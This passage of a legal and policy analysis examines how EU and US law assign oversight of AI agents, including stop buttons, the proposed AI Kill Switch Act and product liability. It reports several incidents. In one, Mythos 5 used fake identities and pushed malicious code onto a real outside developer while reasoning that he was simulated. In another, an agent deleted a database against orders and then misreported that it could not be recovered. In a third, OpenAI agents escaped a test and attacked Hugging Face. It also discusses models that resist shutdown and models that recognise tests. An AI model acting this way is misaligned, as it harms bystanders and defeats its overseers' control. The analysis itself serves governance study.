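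The firm's argument is weak for an agent that acts faster than anyone can correct it. A stop that cuts off the program is conventional, inexpensive software, so it is hard to see why only sending the model a message asking it to stop would be proportionate. If the firm builds a stop that the agent cannot reach, the system probably complies with the requirement even if the model would never stop when asked.

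The firm might never learn about the failures. It has to test the button, but the Act does not expressly require it to test whether the model resists shutdown, or set a number of presses. If the true failure rate is 2%, 20 presses would show no failures about two-thirds of the time, and the firm would need 149 presses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own conformity, so no outside body repeats the test.

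A test also goes out of date when the Californian developer updates the model behind the tool, and results from one kind of work don't reliably predict results from another. Qwen 3.8 27B failed 0.9% of tests on one ShutdownMod benchmark and 11.7% on the other. Benchmark sessions are also easy to recognise as tests. Two AI judges put the average probability of being an evaluation at 95% or more for benchmark sessions and at 79% for the developers' sessions, about the same as for genuine use. Replaying a customer's real sessions would therefore be a better test than inventing scenarios, and the firm could do so cheaply if its customers agree.

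That leaves the retailer, which would find out whether the stop button works only when it needed to use it. Even then, the recruiter might not notice that the agent had silently carried on, unless a separate display showed whether it was still acting. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. For agents, the main thing missing was a technical means of stopping them. The 80% figure is only a rough guide because two language models coded the incidents.

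### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give control of the kill switch to the companies that run the largest models. Congress had not enacted it by early October.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. If a processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is between the EU's threshold and California's. As computing gets cheaper, the number of operations needed to reach the threshold will rise automatically. The bill applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that contains one, if the company offers the technology to others as an online service or in a similar way and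 earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A bank that only uses a model internally is not covered.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to write rules within 90 days of enactment. The rules must require each company to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also lists the ability to throttle a model. The bill itself requires the department to consider graduated measures, including throttling, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

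A company must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill has four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

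A Reuters report, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), summarised the last of these as a risky action the developer did not intend. The bill's wording instead concerns the system's goal and includes operators, so a model that follows its developer's intentions but defies the company running it could qualify. Three of the four kinds require no damage, which gives the bill a far lower threshold than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

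The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. The company must preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it has obeyed. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company may also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Under the bill, the Secretary has to wait for an incident even if the evidence of danger is strong, although Lieu's office describes the power as applying to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

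None of the four kinds applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so every result from Palisade and from Biyani and colleagues would fall outside the reporting duty. The exclusion is sensible because a company that had to report each failed test would soon run fewer tests. But if a model defeated a shutdown command in 90% of laboratory runs, the company would have no duty under this bill to tell anyone until the model did the same thing in real use, when it would have to notify Homeland Security.

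The bill also doesn't define "other structured testing", so it is unclear how the bill applies to an agent that leaves the test environment. News reports linked the bill to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The bill's text is date-stamped 13 July, so the drafters probably settled the exclusion before they knew of the case.

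Semafor raised a different concern, that capable models might resist the switch by disabling it or copying themselves elsewhere. A company can prevent a model from disabling the switch by cutting off its servers from somewhere the model cannot reach, but this does not stop copies already running on someone else's servers.

### A deployer's stop and a developer's stop

Article 14 gives the deployer a stop button, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give one to the company that runs the model. A recruiter with the deployer's button can halt one agent within seconds and knows which rejections went out by mistake. But the recruiter cannot tell that agents at 400 other companies are making the same error, and the button does not stop those agents.

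The developer may see a pattern across running copies of a model and can stop them all at once, but it doesn't know which copies are halfway through moving a file. It also loses money for every hour they are shut down, which is a reason to let someone else order a shutdown.

A developer may be able to stop a model only by cutting off every user, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Any agent using Fable 5 at the time of the withdrawal lost its model mid-task. The government used export-control powers because no US law on AI provided for such an order.

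The German firm's agent should therefore reach a safe state both when the recruiter presses stop and when the model becomes unavailable. Article 14(4)(e) covers only the first case. Article 15, on robustness, mentions backup and fail-safe plans as an option for providers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. A company under an order would have to warn its users as far as practicable, though not necessarily before the model stops.

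Perez would require the ability to stop an agent at several points, including the infrastructure it runs on, using controls the agent cannot alter. This is more convincing than relying on either switch alone, although each additional switch is another that an impostor could press. A downloaded model has no developer's switch.

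## AI agents outside the high-risk categories

Article 14 requires a stop button only for high-risk systems, and a company can give an AI agent a great deal of power without making it high-risk. Suppose an Irish software firm sells a general-purpose agent, built on the Californian developer's model, that can read files, run commands and send messages. The French retailer rents it to maintain the software of its online shop, handle a purchasing manager's email and rank job applicants.

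### Three jobs for one agent

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from its help desk for the Act, an agent typically consists of a general-purpose model plus an interface, which makes it an AI system. It is therefore high-risk only if it meets the ordinary test in Article 6. None of the three jobs involves a product that EU law already regulates, so the agent is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the list in Annex III. The provider determines that purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The analysis assumes for now that the Irish firm sells the agent only for the job being discussed.

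The entry closest to software maintenance covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, road traffic and digital infrastructure. An online shop is none of these, and even a cloud computing company could probably use the agent without it being classified as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component has to protect the infrastructure physically, and a member state must have identified the company as critical. A fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but a tool that manages fault tickets does not. An agent that could erase every customer's data would presumably not qualify either, because lost data is not physical damage.

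The statute is somewhat wider than the Commission's draft, which lists only protective functions for critical infrastructure. The Commission published that draft two months before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, became law. As amended by the Omnibus, the statute's definition of a safety component still includes one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". An agent that maintains a waterworks' control software could fit those words even if its job is not to protect anybody.

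Managing email is not a listed high-risk use, but the purchasing manager could easily ask the agent for something that is. If the agent reports how quickly each member of the team answers suppliers, it monitors workers' performance and behaviour, which is a listed use. The software agent's use would likewise be high-risk if it assigned bug reports to engineers according to their past speed, but not if it assigned them according to who is available.

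Ranking job applicants is clearly on the high-risk list. The draft covers any tool that "appreciably influences" who gets hired, even if a recruiter can overrule it. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. In recruitment, the Commission would exempt an agent that checks a lawyer's bar membership, files CVs in a searchable database, or schedules interviews. Ranking fits none of the four exceptions. Like credit scoring, it is also a form of profiling, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

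The Irish firm can't avoid this by dividing the work among several small agents. The draft treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so an agent that only schedules interviews could lose its exemption when it is part of a chain that ranks the candidates.

### When the firm sells one agent for everything

The Irish firm probably advertises its agent for general office work, which may make the whole product high-risk. The European Commission wrote in the general part of the draft that a broadly marketed system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the firm's website shows the agent shortlisting job candidates.

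The firm would then have to design the agent for human oversight however its customers used it. Read literally, Article 26 would also require a customer that uses the agent only for email to assign an overseer, because it applies to deployers of high-risk systems however they use them. If the firm clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, the agent is not high-risk, and a retailer that ranks applicants with it anyway becomes a provider itself. So "only the third job brings oversight duties" is true of an agent sold for one purpose, and roughly true of a general one whose provider has clearly excluded hiring.

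*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which presents an agent safety benchmark, uses almost the same hiring example and concludes that the provider's duties fall on whoever supplies the general-purpose agent. It relies on the Commission's statement that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. But that statement concerns people who review the output, and it doesn't settle who is responsible when a customer chooses a use the supplier has excluded. The paper also warns that the rule on linked agents could make all general-purpose models high-risk. This seems wrong, because the rule applies to systems configured for a high-risk purpose, and a model on its own is not a system.

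### The rules that still apply

For software maintenance and email, the retailer and its suppliers are far from free of law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of agents must follow alongside the AI Act. The main rules for the two jobs are these:

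| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires here |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | The Irish firm and the retailer | Measures to support staff's understanding of the agent |
| Transparency (AI Act, Article 50) | Mainly the Irish firm | A supplier who corresponds with the agent must learn that it is an AI, unless that is obvious |
| GDPR | The retailer, and the firm where it handles data on the retailer's behalf | Security suited to the risk for customers' data and for the people in the manager's inbox |
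| Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 | Makers of digital products; organisations in listed sectors | Secure products; management of security risks |
| Model duties (AI Act, Articles 53 and 55) | The Californian developer | Documentation, and assessment and reduction of systemic risk |

The Act's prohibitions also apply. The Commission's help desk singles out harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, which a provider may have to design the agent to prevent.

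None of these rules expressly requires the retailer to record the agent's commands, test it on a copy of the shop before connecting it to the real one, provide a stop button, or assign someone to watch it. For systems below the high-risk level, the Act only encourages codes of conduct and voluntary compliance with the high-risk requirements (*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, 2026). *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes such systems as "mostly unregulated" under the Act.

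Data protection law comes closest to filling the gap. A retailer that lets an untested agent delete customer records, with no working backup, has probably failed to secure them as the GDPR requires. Losing a product catalogue the same way would not breach the GDPR, because a catalogue contains no personal data. The retailer also can't recover its losses under the Product Liability Directive, which covers software but compensates people rather than companies and excludes data used for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract with the Irish firm.

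### Two accidents

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

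If this happened to the French retailer today, it would be hard to find a provision of the AI Act that anyone had breached. Writing software is not a listed high-risk use, so the retailer has no duty under Article 26 to assign an overseer or keep logs. The Californian developer has a duty to assess systemic risks, but the loss of one database is too small to count as one. In July 2025, that duty was still a few weeks from taking effect. If the database held customers' details, however, destroying them would be a personal data breach under the GDPR, even if it was accidental. The retailer would have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach was unlikely to put customers at risk. Whether the retailer had also breached its security duty would depend largely on its backups and on why the agent had permission to delete live data.

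The other accident cost less, and the agent didn't disobey an order. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic told its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit, which included choosing the stock, setting prices and managing inventory. Claude lost money in the first month because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

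Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent that acted as chief executive. Results improved substantially in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at more than $1,000, although the newspaper mentioned only hundreds of dollars in its headline.

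EU law did not apply in New York, but a newspaper running the same vending machine agent in Paris would probably not have breached the AI Act. Running a vending machine is not a listed high-risk use, and employees who know they are bargaining with an AI have the information Article 50 is meant to give them. The supervisor that Anthropic added was another AI agent. This would not be enough for a high-risk system, because Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people. Outside that category, a company may let one agent supervise another without assigning a person to oversee either.

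The agent never resisted its operators. Its customers talked it into small, bad deals, so a stop button would have done little to help the newspaper unless someone had been checking the accounts. The loss was about a millionth of the property damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53.

### Whether general-purpose agents should count as high-risk

The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, argued in 2025 that agents with many possible uses should be presumed high-risk unless their providers exclude high-risk uses. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), which presents the group's analysis, describes an agent as a general-purpose model with added "scaffolding", the software through which it uses tools and acts.

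There is a good case for the presumption because the Irish firm knows more than the retailer about what its agent can do and is best placed to build in logs and a way to stop it. If the firm could avoid the high-risk rules by not mentioning hiring, it could sell to recruiters and leave them to discover that they had each become a provider. The Commission's draft largely adopts this position, but under the draft, whether the high-risk rules apply depends on how the provider presents the product.

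The opposing view is that classification by use is deliberate and proportionate. The Commission describes the high-risk category as "targeted and proportionate" and the list of uses as exhaustive, so most AI systems are not subject to the high-risk requirements. If every possible use counted, an agent used almost entirely to manage calendars would need a risk management system and a conformity assessment because someone might one day use it to assess a CV. The Partnership on AI, in a paper on agents that is not specific to the EU, wants policymakers to gather evidence before they write prescriptive rules, for instance in sandboxes where companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up such a sandbox for the systems it supervises.

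The presumption would usefully settle who is responsible when a company uses a general agent for hiring. It would help much less in the case of the deleted database. The Irish firm can rebut it by consistently excluding hiring and the other listed uses, which would leave its software customers in the same position as before. The Commission cannot add software maintenance to the list, because Article 7 allows new uses only within the eight existing areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Legislators would have to amend the Act, perhaps by adding a test based on what an agent has permission to delete or spend.

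Even then, the high-risk requirements might not suit agents well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) are a poor fit for systems that carry out long tasks. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of its steps right and its errors are independent. It will still make at least one mistake in about a third of tasks that take 400 steps, since 0.999^400 is roughly 0.67. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the mistake is a misspelt file name or a deleted database. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

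The Commission's help desk considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, but calls its regulatory thinking "only preliminary at this stage". The AI Office is monitoring the technology and has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating agents' safety and security. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer takes over a provider's duties. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation on the draft classification guidelines to 23 July 2026, and the final version is due by the end of the year. Until then, the passage on linked agents is only a proposal, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

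### Who decides what the agent may touch

The Californian developer has duties whatever the retailer does with the agent. The Code of Practice lists a model's autonomy and access to tools as sources of risk, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of them. The developer might respond by training the model to ask for confirmation before it deletes anything. But the retailer decides whether the agent gets the password to the live database, and no loss-of-control rule in the EU or California applies to that decision.

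The risk from an agent depends heavily on the access its deployer gives it. Suppose 10,000 companies use an agent, and 200 of them let it change live data without a backup. If each of the 200 runs 1,000 sessions a year, and the agent mistakenly issues a destructive command in one session out of 10,000, they will lose 20 databases a year (200 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000). The developer, which may not know who these companies are, could halve the losses by halving the model's error rate, but that might take months. The companies could nearly eliminate the losses in an afternoon by giving the agent a copy of the data to work on.

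The Irish firm, which sits between the developer and the retailer, chooses the agent's tools and could require confirmation before every deletion, a design safeguard like Replit's separation of its databases. The AI Act barely regulates these choices if the agent is not high-risk and the firm has not itself become a model provider. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what the three companies know about each other. The developer has test results that the retailer never sees, because the full Model Report goes to the AI Office, while the retailer knows which passwords it has handed out.

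Interactions between agents can cause harm even when no single agent makes a mistake. Suppose a retail purchasing manager's email agent negotiates umbrella orders with a supplier's sales agent, and the two agree on slightly larger orders each week in return for slightly better prices. Every message looks reasonable, but by autumn the retailer has a two-year supply. A developer that read all the messages would still not know how much stock the retailer already had. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code acknowledges risks from interaction between agents but gives no guidance on how to reduce them or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

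## The UK AI Security Institute test and the split of responsibility

A developer shapes how a model tends to behave, and whoever runs an agent on that model decides what the agent can access. In July 2026, there were failures in both areas during a UK AI Security Institute test, and the agent acted against programmers who were not involved in the test.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British science ministry, was measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. It asked Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of Anthropic's Fable 5, to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards, which are filters that block dangerous activity. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment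 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), both published on 23 October, examine what followed.

In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly put the intended route into the network off limits. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and concluded that it could get in through an open-source software project whose developers had no connection to the test. The model submitted malicious code under a false identity and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the code in isolation and warned the maintainers, and the project never accepted the code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model kept going until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

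The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute found no resulting harm and stressed that no model had escaped, since the agents used a connection it had given them.

### What the replays found

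Both organisations replayed the worst run with a simulated internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's replays. When restarted from an early point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects that a kind of "momentum" kept the model going.

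For the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the model submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet with only about four in place, it answered more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

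Timing probably explains why Anthropic's early edit worked and the institute's edits did not. But Anthropic also wrote the concern into the model's own reasoning, while the institute supplied evidence and left the model to draw the conclusion. If timing is the reason, clear instructions at the start could prevent many such attacks, but once an attack has begun, someone outside the model has to stop it.

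When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model also often argued that he or she was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such files. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they lack the training data to confirm it.

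The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the case was a fluke, and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in 8%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement that its tools were returning fabricated results.

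Mythos 5.1, the successor, did so in 0.3% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the lower rate. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the institute can't tell how much of the improvement would last outside one.

### What each side controlled

| Subject | Who controlled it | What happened |
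|---|---|---|
| The model's dispositions | Anthropic | Mythos 5 tended to treat outsiders as part of the exercise |
| Safeguards | Both: Anthropic built the filters and let the institute disable them | Off |
| Permissions | The institute | Open internet access, and no instruction against deceiving people |
| The task | The institute | In some runs, faulty instructions ruled out the intended route |
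| Monitoring | The institute | General security monitoring, with nothing built to watch the runs live |
| The decision to stop | The institute | All runs ended within an hour of the alert on 28 July |

The one-hour response time in the last row is good, but it is measured from the alert, and the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. UK AISI noticed them only because data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, the institute might have learned of the attack from the maintainer.

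Responsibility for the safeguards is shared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the model as "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes". The institute wanted to measure the most a model could do, and a filter that blocks attacks would have made the measurement inaccurate. The EU's Code of Practice expects signatories to give testers much the same access.

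### The AI Act applied to the case

The EU AI Act does not govern this case, because the institute is a British government body testing in its own research environment. But suppose a public institute in the Netherlands had run the same test.

The Dutch institute would be a deployer, a term that includes public authorities. It would probably be a provider too, because it built an agent around the model and put that agent into use for its own purposes. Neither role would bring many duties, because a hacking exercise is not a listed high-risk use. The institute would therefore not need an overseer, logs or a stop button under the Act. It might also claim the exemption for AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Anthropic could hardly claim that exemption for Mythos 5, because it supplies the model to customers.

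Even the transparency rule in Article 50 would probably not cover the case, because it applies only to systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", and the institute never intended its agent to write to anyone.

That leaves Anthropic, which would have to assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55. One attempted attack, like the loss of one database, is too small to count as a systemic risk, but it is strong evidence about how the model could behave elsewhere.

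#### What Anthropic would have to tell the institute

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give information to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Under Annex XII, it must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, input and output formats, the technical means needed for integration, and the training data. Annex XII does not require results of behavioural tests. Providers of systemic-risk models have to document those for the AI Office under a different annex.

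The Dutch institute could argue that Anthropic had to disclose a tendency to attack bystanders as a "limitation", but a provider can disclose only what it knows. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour in alignment tests as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". A month before the incident, Anthropic (2026) revised the card, correcting its summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low". A customer who had read everything available in July would have felt reassured. In the institute's later scenarios, however, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. That comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more. UK AISI explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed an instruction to leave outsiders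 alone.

#### When a user becomes a provider

Article 25 sets out three ways to take over a provider's duties: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving a system a high-risk purpose, as a company may do by feeding CVs into a chatbot. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system.

The Dutch institute did none of these things. Removing a safety filter can be a substantial modification, but it has consequences under Article 25 only if the system is already high-risk and remains so. An organisation can therefore remove the safeguards from a general agent and connect it to the internet without taking over any of the developer's duties.

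A separate rule covers people who change the model itself. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^26. If the modifier can't find out the original figure and the model carries systemic risk, the Commission instead uses a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is one-thirtieth of the limit in this example.

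The institute's changes used no training compute, because the filters are separate programs and switching them off leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Even retraining the model to be more aggressive might take only 3 × 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, which would be far below the threshold. Compute is easy to count, and the rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, but compute is a poor indicator of whether a change has made a model more dangerous.

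### What contracts can shift

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, specifying the information and technical help the suppliers must provide. For other systems, the parties can largely set their own terms. Anthropic could allow the Dutch institute to disable the filters only if the institute blocked all internet addresses except a few download sites, watched the runs live and kept someone on call to end them. It could also require the institute to reimburse any damages Anthropic had to pay.

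A promise like that settles only who pays in the end. The Commission could still fine Anthropic for failing to assess systemic risk, even if the institute had promised to do all the testing. The maintainer has signed nothing, so a clause between Anthropic and the institute cannot take away any claim the maintainer has against either of them.

Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. A national institute can negotiate its terms, while the French retailer that rents an agent for its online shop will usually have to accept standard terms. If those terms make the customer responsible for everything the agent does, the party that knows least about the model bears the liability.

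### What liability law adds

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that such incidents have raised questions about liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, changes some of the liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Mythos 5 was on the market before that date, so a claim over the July test would fall under the 1985 directive, which, unlike the new one, does not mention software.

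The maintainer would probably get no compensation under either directive, because the attack wasted time and perhaps caused some worry. The new directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but it doesn't cover wasted working hours.

Suppose instead that the test takes place in 2027 with a newly released model, and the maintainer accepts the code, which then destroys photographs on 5,000 home computers. Each owner loses €200, for a total of €1 million. The 1985 rules excluded losses below €500, but the new directive has no such minimum.

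The owners would have a serious case against the developer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and under a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. In most member states, the developer could argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the model. That defence would be hard to maintain for this kind of conduct after the publications of October 2026.

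A better defence is that the developer never marketed the product in this form. UK AISI noted that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5. If one of those organisations had caused the loss, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that someone else chose to leave out the classifiers.

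The directive gives the owners much less recourse against the institute. It makes manufacturers, importers and some other businesses in the supply chain liable, but not users. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can count as a manufacturer, but only in the course of commercial activity, and a public body running a test is not selling anything. The owners would have to rely on national law and, in most cases, prove that the institute was careless.

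The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

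The withdrawal would matter less to these owners than to most victims, because the British institute published an account of its own mistakes, and few companies would give claimants such a document. The institute admitted, for example, that it had not revisited its view of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

### Who should carry the duty

One view is that the duty belongs with whoever shapes the model. Only Anthropic could change Mythos 5's dispositions, and it could do so for every customer at once. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a different test, so the British institute's mistakes can't fully explain its behavior. Anthropic also had the means to detect the conduct, and concluded that Fable 5's production safeguards would have flagged it immediately. A duty on developers might even have been easy to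 meet, if retraining is why Mythos 5.1 behaves better.

It is unclear whether that is the reason. A regulator that judges developers by test results may reward models that recognise tests. A developer also cannot see every network its customers build. In an earlier set of incidents, Anthropic found that its models had been told they had no internet access, although an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

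The case for putting the duty on whoever grants access is simpler. The agent needed the internet to download tools, so a short list of permitted sites would probably have been enough for the task and would have kept it away from the maintainer. UK AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. These controls do not depend on understanding the model's motives, or on the model behaving the same way in a test as outside it. UK AISI has since accepted the principle for its own work, writing that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

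This argument works well for a government laboratory but less well for a retailer. UK AISI specialises in testing dangerous models, and it still misjudged this one. The French retailer would have had less reason to expect an attack on strangers and fewer people to notice it. Strict liability for testers could also discourage the tests that reveal such behaviour, although a duty limited to network controls and live monitoring would restrict testing far less than a ban on realistic conditions.

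The facts fit a shared duty best. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about 21% of its runs. If a restricted network had stopped 19 attempts in 20, about 1% of runs would have reached an outsider. If better training had cut the attempts to a tenth, about 2% would have. Both measures together would have brought the figure to about 0.1%. That last figure holds only if the two protections fail independently. They may not, because a model that is better at hiding its intentions may also be better at getting round a network filter.

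One objection to splitting responsibility is that each side will rely on the other, or blame it afterwards. In an August statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". This wording emphasised the evaluation. Both organisations later examined the model's behaviour in detail, but neither had a legal duty to publish what it found about the other's part.

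A shared duty would therefore have to specify what each party must do. The developer would test whether the model acts against outsiders, tell customers the results, and set conditions for disabling safeguards. The party running the agent would restrict its access, monitor it in real time, and be able to end the run. Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act impose some of the developer's duties, but EU law has nothing comparable for an organisation running an agent outside the high-risk categories.

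Victims would still need someone to compensate them. The Product Liability Directive makes each liable business responsible for the whole loss and leaves the businesses to divide the cost among themselves. Extending that rule to professional users of AI agents would let the 5,000 owners claim their €1 million from either the developer or the institute. It would also expose the French retailer to claims for behaviour it could neither predict nor remove through training, so legislators would probably have to limit the extension to users who had removed a safeguard or ignored the developer's conditions.

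## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and a developer's own use of its models

In the British test, Anthropic supplied the model and a government institute ran the agent. In the largest incident of July 2026, OpenAI did both. It was testing its models on its own computers when hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No customer was using the models, and OpenAI never meant to release the one behind most of the attack. The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not cover a hacking exercise, so only the rules for model developers could have applied, and in the EU it is disputed whether they did.

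### From the first signs to disclosure

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model gets a program with a known flaw and has to produce a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates:

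| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, agents begin leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplies software packages |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through that server; an OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop the run |
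| 5 to 7 July | The server has failed, and responders discover that agents had taken administrator control of it; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
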